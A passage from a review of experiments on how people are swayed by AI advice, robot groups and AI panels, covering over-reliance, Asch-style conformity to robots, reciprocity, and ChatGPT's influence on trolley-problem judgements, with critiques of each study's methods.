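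People with an extra step did better when the AI was wrong but were no more accurate across all questions, so they must have done worse when it was right. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time when they saw a correct suggestion at once, and about 67% when an extra step came first. This is a rough calculation, and the gap may be due to chance, but it suggests that a step that makes people more willing to reject bad advice can also make them reject some good advice. Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs and how serious each kind of mistake is.

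Participants also found the designs with the extra step more complex. Across the experiment, the more participants liked and trusted the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. The benefit of the extra step may also depend on how much people enjoy demanding mental work. Among those who enjoy it, the share who correctly chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove.

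Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. Their own results are consistent with that, but they pool three versions of the experiment, in which people either decided, waited or clicked a button before seeing the recommendation. Waiting or clicking may have helped just as much as deciding first.

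### Practice without the AI, and bias after it has gone

An organisation might also hope to protect its staff by letting them learn a task on their own before giving them an AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this in the last of its three experiments. Participants judged images of tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light ones meant that the patient had a fictitious disease, and for the other half, more light cells did. The AI displayed "positive" or "negative" above each sample. It was always wrong about samples in which the two colours were split 40 to 60, and right about all the others.

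The mistakes were visible to anyone who looked carefully. In the first experiment, 84 students without the AI misjudged 0.7 of the ten problem samples on average, while 85 students with the AI misjudged 2.2. Both groups saw the same cells, so the AI's label alone accounts for the extra errors.

In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, some starting with it and others without it. The table shows how often they misjudged the problem samples.

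| Order | Errors in the first half | Errors in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| With AI, then without AI | 37% | 33% |

People who first worked alone judged 93% of the problem samples correctly, but then made as many mistakes with the AI as people who had used it from the start. Noticing that the AI was fallible wasn't enough to prevent these mistakes, since about 81% of all participants said they had spotted errors in its advice. However, the spread of the scores suggests that some people followed the AI on nearly every problem sample and others on hardly any.

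This doesn't contradict the results with meals, because Vicente and Matute's participants had no first answer to compare with the AI's label. They had practised on similar samples, but once the AI was on, they saw each new sample and its label at the same time. If people had to judge every sample before the label appeared, they might notice the contradiction more often and recount.

The other row of the table shows, more surprisingly, that people who began with the AI kept making its mistakes after it was switched off, even though the screen told them it was off. Their error rate fell from 37% to 33%, a drop that was not statistically significant, while people who had never used the AI made errors 7% of the time. In the second experiment, with 199 people, the bias faded more but didn't vanish. The error rate of those who had used the AI fell from 35% with it to 18% without it, compared with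 5% among people who had worked alone throughout.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have grown used to reading the label instead of the sample and needed time to start looking carefully again. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI, so that a sample with slightly too few dark cells now looked positive to them. In the third experiment, errors did not decline over the 40 trials without the AI, although they should have if people had only needed time to readjust.

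People's judgements of samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells also favour the second explanation. The AI had never labelled any of these samples, and the instructions gave no way to classify them. In the third experiment, people who had already worked with the AI judged 74% of them in the direction of its bias, compared with 53% among people who hadn't used it yet. In the second experiment, the figures were 58% and 43%. Since the participants had no AI opinion to agree with and nothing to gain by agreeing, they seem to have adopted the AI's standard as their own, which is closer to private acceptance than to public compliance. Asking people to decide without the AI therefore won't always show what they would have thought if they had never used it.

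## Whether groups of machines exert social pressure

In the experiment with two Furhat robots, people rarely changed an answer unless both robots disagreed with them. This could be informational influence, if people took the robots' agreement as stronger evidence, or normative influence, if they disliked being the only one with a different answer.

An easy question helps to separate social pressure from the use of other people's answers as evidence. People rarely misjudge Asch's lines when they answer alone, so they have little need for anyone else's evidence. Researchers therefore usually treat wrong answers on this task as a sign of social pressure, although some of Asch's participants did believe the group was right.

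### Adults who resisted a group of robots

In *A peer pressure experiment*, Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues (2014) repeated Asch's experiment with four Nao robots, humanoids 58 cm tall. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots. Beckner, Racz and colleagues (2016) give the details of what appears to be the same experiment in *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*. In New Zealand, 23 students answered after four actors, 19 after four robots, and 36 alone. The actors or robots first gave a few correct answers to show that they understood the task, then chose the wrong line in all 30 remaining rounds.

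In a second task, each actor or robot gave the past tense of a verb by adding "-ed", even when that was wrong, as in "runned". The student then gave the past tense of a different verb. The table shows how often students added "-ed" themselves.

| Type of verb | Alone | After four robots | After four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted past tense (run, ran) | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Two accepted past tenses (dive, dived or dove) | 39% | 43% | 59% |

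The robots spoke with recordings of the actors' voices. If people picked up the "-ed" ending just by hearing it, the robots should have had as much effect as the actors, but their effect was only a fifth to a quarter as large and not statistically significant. The robot group had only 19 students, so the robots could still have had a modest influence. On the easy lines, they had no apparent influence, since students made mistakes in 2% of rounds when alone and 1% with the robots.

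Shiomi and Hagita (2016), in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?*, tried a larger group and a harder task. Six Sota robots, each 28 cm tall, judged lines that differed by only 1 to 3 mm and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. Each of the 20 participants did the task under three conditions: alone, with robots that answered one after another, and with robots that answered in unison and then all looked at the participant. People felt more pressure when the robots answered in unison, though the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale, and several participants called the robots cute. Participants did not copy the robots' mistakes significantly more often when the robots answered in unison than when they took turns.

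Shiomi and Hagita compared conformity only between the two conditions with robots, so this result can't show whether the robots swayed people at all. To find out, they would have had to check how often people working alone picked the same wrong lines. People made more mistakes with the robots in unison than they did alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated Asch's easy line-judging task. Sixty adults in Plymouth, England, judged 18 sets of lines alone, with three human confederates, or with three Nao robots. The group answered before the participant and was wrong in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the human group cut the odds of a correct answer by about four fifths, and 83% of participants' mistakes matched the group's answer. Adults with the robots were about as accurate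 as adults alone. Each condition had only 20 people, so the robots may have had a small effect, but the margin of error excludes one as large as the human group's. Vollmer and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that everyone automatically treats computers as social actors.

### Children, and adults on a video call

Vollmer and colleagues also tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 22 with the robots and 21 alone. In the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong, the children with robots were less accurate than those tested alone, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Each set had two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. In the six rounds where the robots were right, the children with robots did no worse than the others, so the robots hadn't simply distracted them.

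No children faced a group of other children, so the experiment can't show whether robots sway a child as much as classmates would. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the robots may have gained authority from the adult experimenter, in which case some of the pressure came from a person. The adults and children also received different instructions. The adults read that the study was about visual discrimination in humans and robots, which gave them a reason to expect mistakes from the robots. The children heard that they were taking an "eye test", and may have assumed that the robots were good at it.

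Adults sometimes conform to robots too. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023), a paper on human-robot interaction (HRI), describes an online experiment by Elson, Derrick and Merino in which 119 young adults did Asch's line-judging task in a simulated video call with seven Nao robots. About 52% never conformed, roughly twice the share in Asch's experiment. The rest conformed at least once, though some of them may just have misjudged a line. Conformity fell after the first half of the session, perhaps because people noticed how often the robots were wrong.

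### Harder questions and larger groups

In the picture game, three toy robots influenced adults on questions with no obvious answer. The difficulty of the questions can't fully explain this, because the four robots in New Zealand had no detectable effect even on lines that were hard to judge or on verbs with two accepted past tenses. But the New Zealand robots chose the wrong line in every round after the warm-up, whereas the picture-game robots gave plausible answers, so people could more easily believe the picture-game robots were good at the task.

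The size of the group may matter too. In a 2019 experiment reported in *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, Shiomi and Hagita had 54 people judge lines that again differed by 1 to 3 mm, after two, four or six Sota robots had answered. People gave the robots' wrong answer significantly more often with six robots than with two or four, but four robots had no more influence than two. Women conformed more than men. Asch had found that in human groups, opponents beyond the third added little influence.

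Nobody in this experiment judged the lines without robots, so the experiment can't show how many of the matching answers were due to conformity. On lines this hard, someone guessing would pick the robots' wrong line a third of the time. The comparison between group sizes avoids this problem, but each condition had only about 18 participants. Participants' ratings of the robots' influence did not rise with the number of robots.

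A larger group could influence someone by providing more evidence or by exerting more pressure. Six people who judge a line separately provide better evidence than two, but six identical robots may all make the same mistakes. Someone who treats the robots' answers only as evidence should allow for this, but may not think of it.

### A robot among people

Most people are more likely to meet one robot in a group of humans than to be the only human among robots. *Adults still can't resist* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested the first situation with Asch's task and found that adults conformed to a group that included a single robot. This doesn't contradict the results from Plymouth, because the humans in the group could exert pressure even if the robot exerted none.

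The robot's own influence is clearer in the cases where it disagreed with the rest of the group. When the robot gave the correct answer, participants conformed less and became more accurate, although a human dissenter had a somewhat stronger effect. When the robot gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's, participants conformed less but were no more accurate. Asch's task has only three lines to choose from, so more participants must have chosen the robot's line, unless accuracy rose by an amount too small to detect.

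In three studies of mixed groups, Lei, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions*, found that people conformed more when the other members answered quickly and less when they answered slowly. Quick answers had more influence when they came from humans than from robots, which the researchers attribute to differences in how confident the members seemed. A person who answers at once is probably sure, but a robot may answer every question at once, so its speed is a poor guide to its certainty. This fits informational influence, since confidence is a clue to accuracy, but social pressure could also play a part, because people may find it harder to contradict someone who seems sure.

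### Knowing that one is alone

In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (2021), Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues looked for both kinds of influence in one experiment. Sixty-three people played a game of subjective judgement with three robots, giving a preliminary answer and then a final one. The conditions varied how much participants learned about the robots' answers and whether they knew they were in the minority.

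People who learned more about the robots' answers conformed more, which Salomons and colleagues interpret as informational influence. People who knew they were in the minority also conformed more than those who didn't, and they reported more pressure from the robots. The more pressure participants reported, the more often they switched answers. The researchers conclude that the robots also exerted normative influence.

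That second conclusion is less secure, because people who learn that they are in the minority also learn that most of the other players reject their answer. That is a reason to doubt the answer even for someone who doesn't care what robots think. The reports of pressure are also hard to interpret, because people who gave way may afterwards describe the experience as pressure.

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) compares questions of fact with questions of policy. At Heidelberg University, 72 students answered 23 general-knowledge questions and rated their agreement with six statements about economic policy. They later answered again after seeing three bots' answers. The instructions identified them as bots, but each had a nickname and a computer-generated face. On policy, all three bots gave the same answer, normally two points from the student's own on a five-point scale. This answer was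 shifted towards the opposite view for some students and towards a more extreme version of their own view for others, as far as the scale allowed.

On the factual questions, students switched to the bots' answer at an average rate of 63.4%, after subtracting the rate at which they switched away from it. On the policy questions, they moved an average of 22.9% of the way towards the bots' position. Whether the bots opposed or exaggerated the students' views made no significant difference. Students who had done worse on the first round of factual questions conformed more on both kinds of question.

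These figures probably include some changes that the bots didn't cause, because no group answered twice without seeing the bots. The experimenters also presented the first round as practice, while the second determined most of the students' pay and allowed 10 seconds per question instead of 20. A general drift towards moderate answers is less likely to explain the policy result, because it would have moved students towards the bots that opposed them but away from the bots that exaggerated their views.

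The researchers attribute the policy result mainly to normative influence, since these questions have no correct answer. But people can also treat agreement as evidence about which policy is wise, and the researchers mention that three matching answers might look like the product of data or pooled expertise. The students also seem to have experienced the bots as some kind of company. When they later described the others in their group, about 90% did not mention that the others were bots.

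### Panels of AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied groups of AI advisers on questions with known answers. They recruited 348 people for two studies, 260 of them for the first. Each person read 50 short profiles and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered, saw predictions with brief explanations from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right about exactly 70% of the profiles, but the AIs made different mistakes.

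Larger panels of AIs did not make people switch significantly more often. People answered slightly more accurately with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs mattered more. The table shows how often people with three AIs gave up their first answer when it differed from the majority's.

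| Task | AIs | Gave up a wrong answer when the majority was right | Gave up a right answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split 2 to 1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split 2 to 1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split 2 to 1 | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity made people more willing to abandon their own answers, whether right or wrong, so it reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance.

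A person who cared only about accuracy would also follow a unanimous panel more readily. If the AIs' mistakes were unrelated and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds would be:

odds that the majority is right = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^(votes for − votes against)

Three unanimous AIs would then be right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority 70% of the time. The real AIs had learned from the same data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than this, but still evidence.

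The same formula gives 93% for a four-to-one majority, because the margin is again three votes. But people switched less often when four of five AIs disagreed with them (74% of the time on incomes, 38% on reoffending and 42% on dating) than when three unanimous AIs did (84%, 56% and 63%). Unanimity may therefore have its own effect, as it did in Asch's research, where a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity. Or people may respond to the share of votes rather than the margin. The comparison is also rough, because the participants and profiles were different.

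In the five-AI panels, a single dissenter significantly reduced switching on two tasks, from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a minority view can protect people from over-reliance. But on the reoffending task, when people had first disagreed with the majority, 67% of their final answers were correct if the panel was unanimous and only 37% if one AI dissented. The dissenter mainly made them less willing to accept good advice. However, the researchers didn't control when an AI dissented, and dissent was probably more common on difficult profiles, which may explain part of the difference.

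There were few signs of social pressure. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 in all nine groups, and they were not clearly higher for panels than for single AIs. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups, which could be chance. In the second study, 88 people saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone, and they switched about as often as people who saw plain AIs. Some participants did describe pressure, including one who felt "I had to go along" with a majority. Another changed their answer because they thought of the panel as a vote.

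### Returning a favour

Mahmoodi and colleagues found that people yield more to a human partner who has just yielded to them, but not to a computer that has done the same. In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) tested whether people would reciprocate with a humanoid robot. After a length-estimation task, the 50 people whose partner was the robot iCub or a computer took turns with it making the final decision. The partner moved a long way towards the participant's estimates in one block of trials and mostly kept to its own in another.

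Neither group was influenced more by a partner that yielded to them than by a stubborn one. The influence index was about 0.02 lower with the yielding partner for both the robot and the computer, and neither difference was significant. Participants seem to have taken yielding as a sign of incompetence, because the more a partner gave way, the less accurate they thought it was compared with themselves.

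Zonca and colleagues nevertheless see some politeness towards the robot in their results. When the robot yielded to participants, their own first estimates became less accurate and moved further from the robot's, as if they had stopped learning from it. But in their final decisions, which they believed the robot could see, they followed it as much as before. The researchers suggest people didn't want to show an accommodating robot that they had lost confidence in it.

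This explanation assumes that less accurate estimates are a sign of lost confidence, and a further test gave it little support. If people were being polite to keep the robot's goodwill, they should have stopped once they knew it would make no more decisions. They followed it slightly less then, but the drop was not significantly larger than in the computer group. The robot was also out of sight during the task, and people might be more courteous to one in the same room.

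### Pressure or evidence

In these experiments, adults mostly didn't follow robots' answers on easy line-judgement tasks or return robots' favours, as they should have if machines exerted the same social pressure as people. Robots and AI panels influenced adults most clearly when the answer was uncertain, which is when agreement is most useful as evidence. For adults, treating machines' opinions as evidence therefore seems a better general explanation than social pressure.

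This explanation is also hard to refute, because whether or not robots influence people on a difficult question, one can attribute the result to how much people trusted the robots' judgement. One can say, for example, that the robots in New Zealand had no influence because people didn't trust them. To test the explanation, researchers need to measure how accurate participants think the robots are. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what their participants thought of the robots' eyesight.

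Social pressure remains a serious possibility for children, who followed robots' judgments about lines that other children judged more accurately when alone. The robots may also have been too unimposing to pressure adults. In the laboratory groups, the robots of known size were 15 to 58 cm tall, were new to the participants and had no power over them. An employee might find it harder to contradict a system that reports to a manager, though some of that pressure would come from the manager.

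A more direct test could borrow from Deutsch and Gerard, who varied whether the others could tell who had given an answer. Three robots would give every participant the same answers, but half the participants would believe the robots could hear their replies, while the other half would reply in private. Both groups would have the same evidence, so any extra conformity in front of the robots would have to come from concern about how the robots would react. The experimenter would need to stay out of earshot with both groups, because people may worry more about looking foolish in front of a person than in front of a machine.

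## Opinions on moral questions

In the moral dilemmas that psychologists use, the story fixes all the facts and no measurement can settle the answer. A diagnosis is different because a later test may show whether an AI system was right. Someone who switches sides on a dilemma after hearing a machine's opinion hasn't learned any new facts about the case, though they may have heard a new argument or noticed a detail they had skimmed over. The usual reason for deferring to a machine, that it can measure the situation more accurately than a person can, doesn't apply.

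As with choosing a word for a picture, researchers can measure how far people move but can't call it over-reliance.

Many of these experiments use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, would usually sacrifice one person in both cases. A deontologist, who believes that some duties hold regardless of the consequences, would usually refuse to push the stranger. Most people approve of pulling the lever but not of pushing the stranger.

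### ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in various ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. (Newer models' advice on moral dilemmas often favours the option the model itself would choose.) The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them with either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley dilemma. Some participants believed the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". They then said whether the sacrifice was right.

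The advice shifted judgements significantly in both dilemmas, no matter who seemed to give it. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, gives the figures for the bridge dilemma.

| Supposed adviser | Approved of pushing after advice for it | Approved of pushing after advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% |
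| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |

Krügel and colleagues conclude that the adviser's identity made almost no difference. In the bridge dilemma, however, the gap between participants advised to push and those advised not to was 55 percentage points with the moral advisor and 38 with ChatGPT, and the test comparing these gaps narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Every participant received advice, so it's also unclear how much each kind of advice contributed to the gaps.

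A more serious problem is that these results leave out most of the participants. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only 767. They excluded the 59% who, when asked at the end who had advised them and what the advice was, got either question wrong. They had announced this rule in advance, so they couldn't have chosen it to suit the results. But the questions came after the advice, which may have affected who passed. A person who ignored the advice may have forgotten what it was, or assumed that the adviser agreed with them.

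An invented example shows how this could produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose 100 people hear advice for the sacrifice and 100 hear advice against it, and half of each group approves of the sacrifice regardless. Later, 60% of those whose judgement matches the advice identify the advice correctly, but only 30% of the others do. Excluding everyone who gets it wrong leaves 30 people who approve and 15 who don't in the first group, and 15 who approve and 30 who don't in the second. Approval is now 67% in the first group and 33% in the second, although nobody changed their mind.

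This bias could account for the entire ChatGPT gap in the table only if people whose judgement matched the advice passed about 2.3 times as often as the rest. For the moral advisor, they would have to pass about 3.5 times as often. The bias may not have been that strong, but even a weaker one would exaggerate the influence of the advice.

When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without advice, 80% said yes, but only 67% said the same of other participants. 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Yet the judgements people thought they would have made without advice differed according to the advice they had received. The researchers think people adopted ChatGPT's view as their own without noticing. That may be right, but the study's exclusions would produce the same pattern if they removed people who had disagreed with the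 advice and then forgotten it.

### Questions on which advice had no effect

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a group without advice and analysed everyone who responded. In Japan, 111 people answered four questions without advice. About three weeks later, another 1,814 people each answered one of the four after reading advice written by GPT-4. Half of them believed the advice came from an expert.

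| Question | Answers without advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to pull the lever? | 50.5% yes | Moved answers in both directions |
| Is it right to push the stranger? | 22.5% yes | No significant effect |
| 90,000 yen now or 100,000 in a year? | 50.5% now | Moved answers, except when the AI recommended taking the money now |
| A male surgeon with 20 years' experience or a female surgeon with 30? | 21.6% male | More people chose the man when advised to, but advice to choose the woman did little |

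Some of these null results may have occurred only because most people already agreed with the advice. Almost four fifths already preferred the more experienced female surgeon, and a similar share already opposed pushing the stranger. But advice in favour of pushing could have changed many people's answers. With more than 100 people in each group, the study would very probably have detected a gap as large as the 38-point one in the earlier experiment.

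The group without advice came from a separate survey and answered the questions alongside several other questionnaires, so it is less comparable to the groups that received advice. This could obscure a small effect, but it doesn't change the comparison between people advised to push and people advised not to.

Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not change judgements driven by negative emotions, and that Japanese people may be especially hard to persuade in such cases. Another Japanese study, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), makes both ideas less convincing. Its participants, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over, rated the same two actions on a six-point scale, and each then read a ChatGPT argument against their own judgement. Afterwards, 32% moved to the other side of the scale in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge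 dilemma.

Nobody in that study rated the actions twice without reading a counterargument, so some of these reversals might have happened anyway. The format may also explain why people changed their judgements more than in Ikeda's experiment. A counterargument addresses the judgement a person has just given, whereas Ikeda's participants read general advice before answering. In both studies, general trust in AI did not predict who changed their mind. Tamura and colleagues found that people changed more if they had been less confident or had found the judgement difficult. Ikeda found that people who tend to doubt their decisions also changed more, whether the advice seemed to come from an AI or an expert.

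### Cadets advised by a robot or a person

Participants in these experiments read a few lines of advice from a source they had not dealt with before. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 American military cadets who had worked with the same assistant for three months in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a Furhat robotic head for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

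Afterwards, the cadets had to decide who would die in an imaginary war. They chose on a five-point scale from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (1), which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (5), which would kill about 4 million. The scale showed these totals from the start, so advice to minimise deaths gave the cadets a goal without adding any new figures.

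The cadets first chose on their own. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and the median choice rose from 2.0 to 3.0. When the assistant next gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, the median returned to 2.0. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. These shares are almost identical, but the groups were small. The margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference for one type of assistant.

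The study had no control group that chose again without advice, so each cadet's first choice is the only baseline. The second round partly makes up for this. All 34 cadets who changed their choice in that round moved towards protecting civilians, as the assistant now advised. Some of them were returning to their original position, since 16 of the 30 who had changed in the first round ended up where they began. But about a third of all the cadets finished with a choice more protective of civilians than their first one, and only one finished with a less protective choice. Cadets returning to their first answer can't explain that shift, but cadets reconsidering on their own might, because the advice to protect civilians always came last.

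The cadets' comments suggest that many followed the robot without trusting its morals. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another wrote that the robot only saw the end goal. Nobody questioned whether the human assistant was capable of moral judgement, though one cadet called him an idiot. Never more than 8% of the explanations in either group amounted to just doing what the assistant said. Most cadets who changed their opinion gave a moral reason, often the one the assistant had supplied.

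### A bare verdict and a verdict with reasons

In these experiments, the adviser gave its verdict along with an argument or at least a goal. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tried to separate the two. They work at the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a large Russian bank that also develops AI, and they declare no conflict of interest. Their 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. Before judging 12 of these, they heard an answer that went against common moral views.

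One group heard answers to moral dilemmas from six people on a video call, all working for the experimenters. Another heard the same answers from what they believed was an AI system, though an assistant was playing recordings in a robotic voice. A third group heard the supposed AI add one or two sentences of reasons, such as an appeal to the principle of minimising harm. A control group judged the dilemmas without hearing any answers. Participants in the other three groups answered aloud and then wrote an answer on a private form.

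| Who gave the unusual answers | Mean deviation | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI, without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |
| AI, with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |

The deviation is the distance between a participant's answer and a "predicted" answer, averaged over the dilemmas. Venerina and colleagues treat a lower deviation as more conformity. On that reading, reasons made the AI significantly more influential and brought its influence close to that of the human majority, since the difference between 1.23 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance.

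But the paper describes the index in two incompatible ways. A lower score means more conformity only if the predicted answer is the one the AI or the group gave. Elsewhere, the paper says the predicted answers came from the control group, who heard nobody's opinion. Suppose the control group typically rates an action 4 on a five-point scale, and the AI rates it 1. A participant who ignores the AI and answers 4 would match the control group exactly, and so would get the lowest possible score and be counted as fully conforming.

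Interviews with some participants fit the researchers' conclusion better than its opposite. People who heard only the AI's answers dismissed it as a "soulless machine" or assumed its developers hadn't finished training it, while people who also heard its reasons credited it with knowledge of ethics. But the statistical comparison leaves out the control group, so it doesn't measure how far any of the three sources moved people from what they would have said alone. It also compares one AI with six people, and one person might have had less influence than six.

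The last column of the table shows that more than half the answers people gave aloud in front of the six others differed from what they wrote privately, which is a clear sign of public compliance. With the AI, people almost always wrote what they had said. One participant explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." If the AI changed people's answers at all, it was probably not because they feared its disapproval.

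### What the reasons add

Reasons might make a machine's verdict more influential, either because they contain arguments that people hadn't considered or because a machine that can argue seems more competent. But they might hardly matter if people mainly want an excuse for a painful choice.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas to test how much the reasons given for advice matter. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find you could get $300 online. In their third study, 663 people in Britain gave an answer, asked an AI system about some other problems, and then saw its advice to choose the selfish option. One group received sensible reasons, such as the value of the extra income. A second received no reasons, just the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma to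 make it equally long. A third received absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply.

On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none, although people who received them were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons, so these may have helped a little.

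Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough". However, even their version without reasons included the main argument for breaking the promise, because it advised selling the laptop "for more money" and mentioned the $300 offer. Most people can also think of the arguments themselves in a dilemma this familiar.

*Justification optional* (2026), by the same researchers as the 2023 trolley experiment, reports a similar result with 1,269 people. When ChatGPT recommended the sacrifice, between 70% and 77% of people approved of it, with or without an argument. When it advised against the sacrifice, between 23% and 27% approved. Arguments made no difference for a human moral advisor either. This experiment also excluded people who failed questions asked after the advice, so the difference between advice for and against the sacrifice may again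 be too large. This bias matters less when comparing advice with and without an argument, provided that both kinds were about equally easy to remember.

These findings seem to contradict the Russian experiment, where reasons apparently mattered a great deal. The verdicts' plausibility may explain the difference. A sensible adviser might favor selling a laptop to the highest bidder or saving five lives. The supposed AI in Moscow contradicted common moral views 12 times, and when it gave no reasons, many people took its answers for mistakes. A sentence about ethical principles may have been enough to show that it wasn't malfunctioning. If so, reasons work mainly as a sign of competence, which people need only when a verdict looks wrong. This is a guess based on experiments that differ in many other ways, and the problem with the deviation index makes it less certain.

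If competence does matter, people seem to judge it from the current answer rather than earlier ones. In another study by Landes and colleagues, 490 people first saw an AI give either useful or ridiculous advice on other problems. The ridiculous AI, for instance, told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. People rated it far less trustworthy, but its later, sensible advice on a dilemma influenced them about as much as the same advice from the useful AI.

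### Advice as an excuse

*Justification optional* favours a different explanation, that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. This would explain why both chatbots and humans can influence people without giving reasons, since advice can serve as an excuse even without a good argument. Following advice may also just save effort. Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, gives this explanation for four studies in which AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive on moral questions.

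If people wanted an excuse that others would accept, though, they should prefer human advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people could give up some of their own pay to punish others for selfish decisions. They punished decision-makers equally whether the selfish advice had come from an AI or a human, but considered those who had followed a human less responsible than those who had followed an AI. People looking for an excuse would also have reason to mention the advice, but most participants in the first trolley experiment said it had made no difference, and few cadets said they had just done as the assistant advised. People may still use advice to feel less guilty, which is harder to observe.

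If an adviser influences people only by giving them an excuse, its influence should also end once it has gone. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with a language model that argued from either deontological or utilitarian principles, and then judged it again. The utilitarian model's group now leaned towards utilitarian judgements by 0.98 standard deviations more than the other group. After another two weeks, when the participants judged the dilemmas alone, the difference was still 0.73. For deontological judgements, the difference fell from 0.90 to 0.53.

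Lyu and colleagues see this as evidence that people had absorbed the models' arguments. The 20 dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may also have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent. The participants had exchanged thousands of messages with the models, so the result may not apply to a single sentence of advice, given that the cadets changed their position as soon as their assistant did.

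### Separating the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying whether people have already read the arguments. Half the participants would read the main arguments on both sides before giving a first answer, and the other half would read only the dilemma. An AI would then give each participant either a bare verdict or the same verdict with one of those arguments. If reasons persuade by supplying new arguments, including one should increase the AI's influence only among people who hadn't already read it. If it increases influence equally in both groups, reasons are more likely to work as a sign of competence. Repeating a familiar argument could also make it more prominent, so having participants rate the AI's competence before and after its advice would help to distinguish the two effects.

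To test whether people use the AI's advice as an excuse, the experiment could tell participants that someone else will see their choice and can punish them by reducing their pay. Half would learn that this person will also see the AI's advice, and the other half that the advice will stay hidden. Both groups would get the same arguments from the AI, but only visible advice can serve as an excuse to others. Another group should answer twice without any advice. Any comprehension questions about the dilemma should come before the advice, so that the advice can't affect who remains in the analysis.

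## How influence changes with the agent's ability

A more accurate agent deserves more influence. If a person and an agent both estimate a number, and their errors are unbiased and unrelated, the person gets the best final answer by moving this far towards the agent's estimate:

best influence index = (person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (agent's typical error)²]

The best index is 0.5 if the agent's errors are as large as the person's, 0.8 if they are half as large, and 0.9 if they are a third as large. In the length experiment, the partner's errors were half as large as people's own, but the average index was never above 0.35.

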